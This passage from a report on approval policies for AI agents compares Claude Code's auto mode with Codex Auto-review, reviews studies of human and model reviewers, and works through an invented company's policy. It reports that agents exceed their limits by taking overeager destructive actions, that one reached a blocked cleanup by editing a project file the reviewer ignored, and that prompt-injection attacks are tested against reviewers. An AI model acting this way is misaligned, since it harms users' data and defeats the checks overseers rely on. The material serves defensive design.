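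Codex doesn't run an action if the review fails or times out, though OpenAI tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action was unsafe. Claude Code also denies an action when Anthropic's servers handle the review and return no verdict.

### The same actions in both products

The table compares how Claude Code and Codex handle ordinary actions under default settings, with auto mode on in Claude Code and Auto-review on in Codex.

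| Action | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a source file in the project | Allowed without review | Allowed without review |
| Deleting a project file with a shell command | Goes to the reviewer model, which blocks permanent deletion of files older than the session | Allowed without review |
| Fetching a public web page with a shell command | Goes to the reviewer model, which normally allows it | Goes to the reviewer model, because the network is off |
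| Changing a file elsewhere on the computer | Goes to the reviewer model | Goes to the reviewer model |
| Pushing to the project's main branch | Goes to the reviewer model, which normally allows it | Goes to the reviewer model, because the push needs the network |

Claude Code is more cautious than Codex about deletions inside the project. If a developer has an experiment in a file that Git doesn't track, Codex can delete the file without review. Codex's snapshots of the working folder might restore the file, if they work as openoxide describes. But in Claude Code, an ordinary edit that overwrites the file would still skip the reviewer model.

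Codex's approach has the advantage that its sandbox can block actions a reviewer model would wrongly allow. For example, a command inside the sandbox can't reach a cloud database when the network is off. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, which an organisation can combine with auto mode. Using both seems better than relying on either, because the sandbox limits what a mistaken command can reach and the reviewer model can catch some mistakes within those limits.

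Organisations can also add command rules to Codex. Administrators' rules can require approval for a command or forbid it, but they can't allow one. The strictest matching rule applies, so a developer's exception can't override the company's rule. However, if an organisation distributes these rules through OpenAI's online service, and Codex can neither fetch them nor find a valid stored copy, it starts without them. An administrator can prevent this by putting a copy on each computer.

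One of OpenAI's sample rules suggests a command that Anthropic's Claude Code blocks by default. The rule forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, and suggests `git clean -fd` instead. That command deletes every file and folder that Git doesn't track, except those Git has been told to ignore. Claude Code blocks it because it may destroy uncommitted work. Anyone who copies the sample rule should probably change the suggestion.

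### Browsers and desktop applications

Agents that click and type on a screen have different boundaries, because one click can send a message or buy something. Operator, a browser agent OpenAI released in 2025, relied on its model to recognise these actions and prompt the user to confirm them. OpenAI reported that Operator did this in 92% of the test cases where it should have, and that a later version did so in 94%.

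Codex no longer leaves all of this to the agent's judgement. Requests to control an application on the user's computer go directly to the user, even if Auto-review is on, while requests to open a new website in a browser can go to Auto-review. Administrators can switch off either feature. But a user who lets the agent use an email program hasn't approved any particular email, so a person should still confirm messages and purchases that could do serious harm.

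Claude Code's reviewer model also reviews some browser actions. It normally lets the agent open a page the user named, but blocks actions that could send a page's contents or the user's login cookies to another site.

### How the rule on pushing to main changed

When Anthropic first described auto mode, it listed pushing directly to the main branch as a blocked action. The agent could push only to the branch it was working on. In the October 2026 documentation, Anthropic allows pushes to any branch of the current project, including the default branch, which is usually main.

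The reviewer model still checks what the push contains and blocks force-pushes. Pushes to a non-default branch with a name such as "production" or "release" aren't automatically allowed, because they may start a deployment.

The new default suits a developer who works alone and pushes to main all day, but it is riskier for a company whose pipeline deploys whatever reaches main. It is also a little inconsistent, because Claude Code blocks the agent from merging a proposed change that no person has approved but lets it push the same change straight to main.

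A company that relied on the old block now has to write its own rule. It can add an ask rule for commands that begin with `git push`, and Claude Code will show an approval prompt before involving the reviewer model. The rule doesn't match other forms of the command that the agent could write, such as `git -C shop push`. A small program that inspects the full command before it runs can catch more of these. The strongest protection is on the code server, which can refuse any direct push to main however the agent writes the command.

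Other defaults have changed in the same period. Anthropic began with more than twenty block rules, and its documentation now lists more than forty kinds of blocked action, although some of these may be parts of the same rule. Newer entries cover an agent that tries to use its host computer's own credentials, and one that hides private content inside a link to a public sharing site. An organisation that keeps the built-in lists automatically receives both these additions and changes that loosen a rule, such as the change to the rule on pushing to main.

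## How much protection does asking for approval give?

An approval prompt protects a system only if the person who sees it refuses the dangerous actions. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how often people do. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a reviewer model decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

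The study changed only the text of the prompt, so no dangerous command ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

### Do people catch what a reviewer model misses?

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
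|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both human approval and auto mode would have caught 943 commands in this study, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16, so those commands were probably harder for people too.

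Auto mode is now the default mode on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many organisations will therefore be deciding whether to use approval prompts as well as a reviewer model, rather than choosing between the two.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits *prompt fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. But even early in a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of what they missed.

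Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a developer who could lose a month's work might read more carefully. But people are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and it's hard to say which effect is larger. Someone who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so the catch rate means little without the number of harmless commands the testers refused, which Anthropic doesn't report.

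### Why people approve dangerous commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, though it earlier put the figure at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests more strongly that they check prompts less carefully than plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

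Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. Requiring approval too often may therefore lead users to turn the prompts off entirely.

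*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

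Developers who review code carefully also approve some actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

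Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands, production changes and access to sensitive files. The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so it can't show that reading diffs makes developers more careful.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They found that people's decisions depend on the action's scope and risk, how well it fits the task, and where the agent is running. They warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because someone who has approved the same command ten times may just be tired. That is a good reason to be wary of a "don't ask again" button.

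### When people do better

People caught far more in a study that used ordinary errands instead of code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

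One group reviewed all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. A second group reviewed only the 10 actions that a model had flagged. These included all seven unwanted actions, but the group blocked only 53.9% of them. So a reviewer model can flag every unwanted action and still give little protection if a person makes the final decision on each one.

A third group first wrote its own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

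Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts used plain language to describe things that are easy to understand, such as a $25 airport lounge pass. There were at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had a reason to stay alert. Some of the unwanted actions were also nearly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved. The 13.6% and the 59.6% are therefore best read as results for two kinds of prompt, not as general measures of human attention.

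### Can more prompts make a system less safe?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. On the 45th review, the reviewer would therefore have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action.

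Turan applied this to 125 sample actions, each with a risk score from rules or a model. When the reviewer saw all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, even though some of them now skipped review. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success against a policy that requires approval for nearly everything.

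Turan acknowledges that the result follows largely from the assumption that attention runs out. Real reviewers also start with a much lower catch rate. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. But their catch rate fell further as prompts accumulated, so it's plausible that routine prompts make the important ones less useful.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged all of them. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

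This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a production system may prefer to approve each action, and mistakes there do more damage. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If Anthropic flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, then at the published rates about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would look no safer. These flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones nobody can work out how often each mode leads to harm.

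### What the companies' own tests measured

Two rates describe how well a reviewer model works. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

In an earlier test, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its staff. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out actions that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could reasonably be between about 9% and 30%.

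Auto mode's reviewer model works in two stages. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first one blocked. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, so Anthropic gave up some safety to block fewer harmless actions.

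Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from the misjudged consent described earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most blocks can be mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer model would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. So a developer who overrides a block will usually be right, and could easily get into the habit of overriding them all.

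Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attempts to run code, steal secrets or upload files. When the test also included deletions and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%, although OpenAI says most of the missed cases weren't serious. On real traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. OpenAI treats this as a measure of usability. It would show the false-alarm rate only if every request users approved was harmless, and the tester study gives good reason to doubt that.

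Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer model, the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

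The second result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even without it. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review apparently stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version. Willison (2026), who has warned about this kind of attack for years, would like more independent confirmation of the Claude results.

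### Independent tests

Independent researchers have reported much higher miss rates on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear, but it was unclear what the target was, how much the action could affect or how risky it was. In these tests, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions.

Part of the reason is that the agent made 36.8% of its 253 changes by editing files in the project, which the reviewer model didn't check. If a cleanup command wasn't available, for example, the agent might get the same effect by editing the file that records what exists. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer model still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.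 But everyday requests are often ambiguous too, as "clean up old branches" was.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 682 tasks that lead to a specific harm if done carelessly. With no approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with auto mode. The auto mode tests used models from companies other than Anthropic as both the agent and the reviewer, and the two figures come from different programs for running the agent. The results are therefore better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic's customers use.

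They say the improvement is modest because the reviewer model is given the text of a command but not its effects. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project controls what it deletes. In one of their examples, that file makes it delete the source code. A person who sees only the command has the same problem.

They then had each command run first in an isolated copy of the project and showed the reviewer model what had changed. Inside Claude Code, this lowered the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. On a second set of tasks, where the harm was hidden in a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. A stricter reviewer that saw only the conversation blocked more of the hidden harm, but it also blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the harmful ones.

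The authors designed both the method and the second set of tasks, so someone else should repeat the test. The method also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so they switched off the copy's network connection.

### Why the miss rates can't be ranked

| Reviewer model | Test cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Apollo Research's attacks, after the changes | 7% |
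| Claude Code | Commands planted in the tester study | 11% |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous requests from Ji and colleagues | 81% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |

Claude Code's miss rate ranges from 5.7% to 81%, depending mostly on how hard the cases were. Anthropic also changed the reviewer model between some of these tests. Codex's 9.7% and Claude Code's 17% don't show which is safer, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected its cases from real work. The two reviewer models also check different actions. Auto-review doesn't check what Codex does inside its sandbox, so nothing there can count as a miss.

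The false-alarm figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI's reviewer model denied 0.9% of the sampled requests that reached it, which is higher than Anthropic's 0.4%. But most Codex actions never reach the reviewer, and OpenAI puts denials at 0.07% of all actions, which is lower. An organisation would have to run both products on the same tasks, preferably its own, to know which suits it better.

### How many actions need a person?

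If people catch more when they see fewer prompts, it matters how rare the important actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce 8 prompts per 1,000 calls. A user would see the fiftieth prompt after 6,250 calls.

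The estimate is rough. A Claude model labelled each call from its context and couldn't check, for instance, whether a deleted file had a backup. Nearly half the calls came from software work, which involves many small edits. An organisation would also want to require approval for some reversible actions, such as giving someone access to the payroll. The hard part of applying the policy is identifying the 0.8% before they run.

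The same research suggests that a person was involved in some way in 73% of calls, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because the labelling model sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. It also found that experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but interrupt the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting may work well for code, which a developer can correct afterwards, but it's too slow to stop a database deletion that takes a second.

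### When is a prompt worth its cost?

A simple rule can combine the likelihood of a mistake with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that an action is unwanted, *L* the loss if it runs, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *k* the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the company can expect to lose p × L on average. With one, it can expect to lose p × L × (1 − c), plus k. The prompt is therefore worthwhile when

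p × L × c > k

Suppose that one action in 1,000 of a certain kind is unwanted and that each unwanted one costs $50,000. These numbers are only illustrative. With the 13.6% catch rate from the tester study, a prompt saves on average

0.001 × $50,000 × 0.136 = $6.80

With the 5% rate that the testers reached after 50 prompts, it saves

0.001 × $50,000 × 0.05 = $2.50

The cost of asking depends mainly on how long the prompt interrupts the developer's work. Yan's participants took 142 seconds for 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, that is 22 cents per prompt, which is worthwhile even at the 5% rate. But if each prompt breaks the developer's concentration for five minutes, it costs $8.33 and isn't worthwhile at either rate. In that case, the company would do better to leave the actions to a reviewer model or collect them for review once a day.

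If each prompt costs 22 cents, the rule also gives the smallest potential loss that justifies asking. With the same one-in-1,000 chance, that loss is about $1,600 at the 13.6% catch rate and $4,400 at 5%. Deleting a scratch file would lose far less than either amount.

A reviewer model with the 89% catch rate from the tester study would save $44.50 per action on the same assumptions. Also asking a person about everything the model allows would add very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. At 6 catches per 1,053 commands, the extra prompt would save about 28 cents and cost 22 cents. A clearer prompt, or one that appears only a few times a day, might do considerably better.

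Routine prompts also make later ones less effective. A prompt early in a session, at the 17% catch rate, would save $8.50, while the same prompt after 50 others would save $2.50. The 50 routine prompts therefore reduce the value of the next important one by $6, or 12 cents each. It's reasonable to add those 12 cents to *k*.

The rule's result depends on *p*, which few companies know. If the chance were one in 10,000, the $6.80 would fall to 68 cents. The rule also relies on averages, which understate a loss that could close the company and are a poor way to weigh an injury to a patient. A company should base its policy for such harms on the worst possible outcome and use the rule only for ordinary losses.

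If an action passes the test, asking for approval is better than allowing it outright, but forbidding it may be better still. Suppose the agent wants to delete a database that would cost $5 million to lose, again with a one-in-1,000 chance that the deletion is unwanted. A prompt saves $680 on average but leaves an expected loss of $4,320. If the deletion would save only $100 in storage fees, the policy should forbid it. A tested backup that reduced the possible loss to $20,000 would cut the expected loss to $20, even if nobody read the prompt.

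## How does an organisation set its own categories and keep them current?

People catch more problems when they see fewer approval prompts, so an organisation has to be selective about which actions require approval. Governments and cloud providers offer advice on this, but their method is more useful than their examples, because they list only a few actions that need approval and leave the organisation to decide the rest.

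### What the official guidance asks for

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval.

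The agencies don't define "high impact", but they give three examples of actions where a mistake would have serious consequences: resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also advise holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it. The organisation has to classify everything else itself, by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

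The agencies are firmer that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. A reviewer model seems compatible with this if people write the rules and the model only applies them, since the agencies also recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. But a company that only tells a reviewer model to "block anything risky" has left the model to decide which actions need approval.

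The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would have few high-impact actions to approve. The approval rules still matter because a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk action. For example, an agent tidying a test database might find an administrator's password. The agencies want controls that stop an agent from moving from a low-risk task to a high-risk action by itself.

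The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, IMDA, recommends approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data; irreversible actions, such as making a payment; and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. The rule about unusual behaviour could catch a mistake in a normally harmless action, but only if the organisation has records of what is normal.

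Approval tiers can't block an action if they exist only in a policy document. AWS sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility, and advises customers to enforce the tiers at a gateway, a program that every tool call has to pass through.

IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells automation software, set its own categories when it replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket for severity, reversibility and how realistic it would be for a person to review each step. The agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes.

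Dayos puts password resets in its lowest tier and treats them as fully reversible. That is doubtful, because if an impostor obtained the first reset, a second one doesn't undo what they did with the account in between. Dayos audits a sample of these tickets every two weeks, which would be too late to prevent the harm.

### Which texts are binding?

None of this guidance is law. The Australian Signals Directorate describes its material as general and not legal advice. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch notice from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), presents the framework as guidance for organisations. AWS's tiers are a supplier's recommendations to its customers. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it classifies whole systems and doesn't specify which commands need approval.

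The closest thing to a binding text is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from NIST, the US standards institute. Federal agencies must apply it to their information systems, while private companies mostly use it by choice or because a contract requires it. It predates today's agents, but its access rules cover "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well.

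NIST plans to adapt the catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents. In October 2026, both were still only proposed use cases, and the only draft on the project's page was an outline for predictive AI (NIST, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, 2025). The project changed its name that month because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

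### When one approval isn't enough

Some actions are too dangerous to depend on one person's judgement. SP 800-53 has a safeguard for these called *dual authorization*, under which an action runs only if two authorised people approve it. Several controls require it, including these:

| Control | What needs two people |
|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Privileged commands and any other actions that the organisation names |
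| AU-9(5) | Moving or deleting audit records |
| CM-5(4) | Making changes to systems |
| CP-9(7) | Deleting or destroying backups |
| MP-6(7) | Wiping storage media |

The organisation decides what each control covers. For audit records, it can require two people to approve moving them, deleting them or both, according to *Dual Authorization*, a reference page from the security company Tenable. For backups, NIST expects both people to have the expertise to judge whether a deletion follows the organisation's policy. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

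NIST describes dual authorization as a way to reduce insider threats, and it probably works better against a dishonest employee than against inattention. If two approvers each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 75% (0.864 × 0.864), so together they catch only 25%. They could catch even fewer, because each may assume that the other has checked. Two-person approval therefore suits rare actions that both people will take time to review. The person who gave the agent the task shouldn't count as one of the two approvers.

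The Australian Signals Directorate suggests a variation in which several agents must agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is a weak substitute for a second person's.

### Listing the tools and credentials

Larkfield is an invented company with 60 staff that rents musical instruments to schools. Its four engineers use a coding agent to maintain the website, and its office staff use a second agent to manage rentals. To write an approval policy, the company starts by listing every tool the agents can use and what each tool's credential can reach:

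| Tool | Credential | What the credential can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shell on an engineer's laptop | The engineer's own login | The project files, and a key that opens the live web server |
| Database client | One shared account | The test and live databases, for reading and writing |
| Terraform | An administrator key | Everything in the company's cloud account |
| Rental system | An office account | All 9,000 rentals, and email to every school |
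| Staff directory | A support account | Every employee's password and group memberships |

A list of tools alone would have missed the main problem, which is that the database client's account can delete live rentals. The engineers thought of the client as a testing tool.

Larkfield replaces the shared account with two others, one that can only read live data and one that can change only test data. It moves the web server key off the laptops and gives the Terraform key to its build pipeline, which applies approved plans. These changes simplify the policy, because the coding agent can now change live systems only through the pipeline.

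### From effects to outcomes

For each remaining action, somebody who knows the system writes down what it changes, who will notice and what else it triggers. Larkfield's office manager, for example, knows that cancelling a rental not only changes one field but also emails the school and offers the instrument to the next school on the waiting list. Once that school accepts, reinstating the old rental would promise the same cello to two schools.

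GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similar incident at an Australian gym that year. An AI assistant booking classes for a user removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and couldn't reverse the removal.

The office manager then judges the four properties. A wrong cancellation could be severe for a pupil who has a music exam that week. Staff can reverse it only until the next school accepts the instrument. The blast radius is small because the mistake affects two schools. Authorisation varies, because the school may have asked to cancel, or the agent may have inferred a cancellation from an unpaid invoice.

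Larkfield turns these judgements into outcomes as follows:

- Allow the action if a mistake would do little harm, or staff could put it right in time, and either the user's request or a standing permission covers it.
- Ask one person if a mistake could do serious harm, or if nobody has clearly permitted the action.
- Ask two people if a mistake could affect most customers, or if a single dishonest approver could do great damage.
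- Forbid the action if it would remove a safeguard that other rules depend on, or if the agent has no good reason to take it.

This produces the first version of the policy:

| Kind of change | Action | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | Deleting files that the agent created in this session | Allow | Nobody else has used them. |
| Destructive | Deleting rows in the test database | Allow | The data is invented, and a script rebuilds it every night. |
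| Destructive | Cancelling a rental | Ask | Another school may take the instrument within minutes. |
| Destructive | Restoring the live database from a backup | Two people | It erases every booking made since the backup. |
| Destructive | Deleting a backup or an audit log | Forbid | Staff need both to recover from other mistakes. Two administrators can delete an old one by hand. |
| Identity and access | Giving an engineer two hours' access to test logs | Allow | The company has approved this role in advance, and the access ends by itself. |
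| Identity and access | Resetting an employee's password | Ask | The request may come from an impostor, so the approver phones the employee. |
| Identity and access | Granting an administrator role on a live system | Two people | Its holder could take most of the other actions in this table. |
| Identity and access | Changing the agent's own permissions or this policy | Forbid | The agent could then allow itself anything. |
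| Infrastructure | Applying a plan in the agent's own test environment | Allow | A mistake affects nobody else. |
| Infrastructure | Applying a plan to production that keeps every data store | Ask | Customers may lose service, but their data survives. |
| Infrastructure | Applying a plan that replaces or destroys a production data store | Two people | Every school's bookings could disappear. Without a tested copy, the policy forbids it. |
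| Any | Anything that no rule covers | Ask | Nobody has judged its effects yet. |

Other companies could reasonably fill in the table differently. At a company with 5,000 employees, phoning each person who forgot a password would take up nearly all of the helpdesk's time. The company could let the agent reset ordinary accounts after a check on the employee's registered phone, and require a call only for people who handle payments or confidential data.

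### Testing the rules on logged actions

Before switching the policy on, Larkfield applies it to a record of 4,000 actions that its agents took over the previous two weeks. Nothing runs again. A program only works out what each rule would have decided:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Allow | 3,875 |
| Ask | 120 |
| Two people | 2 |
| Forbid | 3 |

The 120 approval requests would come to 12 per working day, mostly for the office manager, because 84 of them are rental cancellations. She checks these and finds that schools requested 78 of them through their own accounts. Larkfield therefore changes the rental system to hold a cancelled instrument for 24 hours before offering it to anyone else, and lets the agent cancel a rental without approval when the school has requested it. Larkfield makes this exception to the usual caution about destructive changes in production because the school has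 authorised the cancellation and staff have a day to reverse it.

Another 21 requests come from actions that matched no rule. The engineers find that 17 of these are harmless and write rules to allow them. That leaves 6 cancellations, 4 unmatched actions and 15 other requests, or 25 in two weeks.

The three forbidden actions are all attempts to delete old backups from a full disk. Blocking them would have been right, but the disk is still full. An engineer sets backups to expire automatically after 90 days, using a credential the agent can't reach.

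Counting prompts measures only how often the policy interrupts people, so the engineers also read a random sample of 200 allowed actions to find dangerous ones that the policy would wrongly allow. In one, the agent saved a list of pupils' names in a folder that outside music teachers can open. The rules had treated this as ordinary file editing, so Larkfield adds a rule about where such lists may go. Even if the sample had contained no mistakes, as many as 1.5% of the 3,875 allowed actions, or 58, could plausibly have been wrongly allowed.

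The record also contains only what the agents happened to do in those two weeks, so Larkfield adds test cases based on public incidents, such as deleting a cloud volume with a token from an unrelated file, or applying a Terraform plan made from an old state file. In its advice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. Larkfield tries this on a copy of its systems. The rule against deleting backups blocks a request made through the cloud provider's command-line tool, but not the same request sent directly to the provider's API. Larkfield fixes this by removing permission to delete backups from the agent's credential.

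### A short list or general criteria?

An organisation could write a policy as a short list of concrete actions, such as "deleting a backup", or as general criteria, such as "anything that could cause serious, lasting harm". The guidance includes both. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate gives three criteria and three examples. Tencent, an IMDA case study, sets its coding agent's defaults by type of tool. The agent may read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or make network requests.

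A list is useful because a program can enforce it and staff can remember it. IMDA also prefers fixed rules for higher-risk actions, because instructions in prompts tend to vary from user to user. People also apply general criteria differently. When a co-author of the tool registry described earlier reviewed a sample of its labels, he agreed with only about half.

Criteria can cover actions that nobody thought to list. Few people would list removing a stranger from a gym's waiting list as a dangerous action, but a rule against taking something away from another person would cover it. A list can also be too strict, since an entry for shell commands treats harmless commands like dangerous ones. An agent may also reach a forbidden result by a route that the list doesn't mention.

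Whether a list can cover every action depends on the agent's tools. Larkfield's rental agent has a dozen functions, so staff can classify every one, and all of its logged actions matched the list. All 21 unmatched actions came from the coding agent, which can write any shell command, so a list for it will never be complete. Larkfield therefore uses criteria to write the list, has a program enforce it, and asks a person about any action that isn't on it. If unmatched actions became too frequent, Larkfield could give the criteria to a reviewer model, but the model shouldn't be able to override the list.

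### Who owns the policy and who may change it

SP 800-53 requires an organisation to name an official who manages its access control policy (control AC-1). An approval policy needs an owner too, or each team will add exceptions for its own convenience. IMDA suggests that leaders define what the agents may be used for and which data they may access, security staff set the minimum safeguards, and product teams build and test the agents.

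At Larkfield, the head of engineering owns the policy, but the person responsible for each system classifies the actions on it. The office manager, unlike any of the engineers, knew what a cancellation triggers. Users of the agents can propose changes but can't approve exceptions for themselves.

The company makes it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen one, because an unnecessary prompt does less harm than losing data. Any engineer can change "allow" to "ask" immediately and explain it the next day. Changing "ask" to "allow" requires approval from both the policy's owner and the system's owner, and another run through the logged actions.

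The policy is a file that the agents can read but not edit. Each log entry records the policy version in force and, as AWS recommends, the reviewer, the time and the reason for the decision. After an incident, Larkfield can tell whether a rule was missing or a reviewer approved something they should have refused.

### What the approver sees

AWS recommends that an approval request describe the action, give the agent's reasoning, assess the impact and include the task's history. IMDA wants requests to be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. It also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted.

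Larkfield puts the facts that a program has looked up first, and labels anything that comes only from the agent:

| Part of the request | What the office manager sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Cancel rental 2231, a cello at Ashby School |
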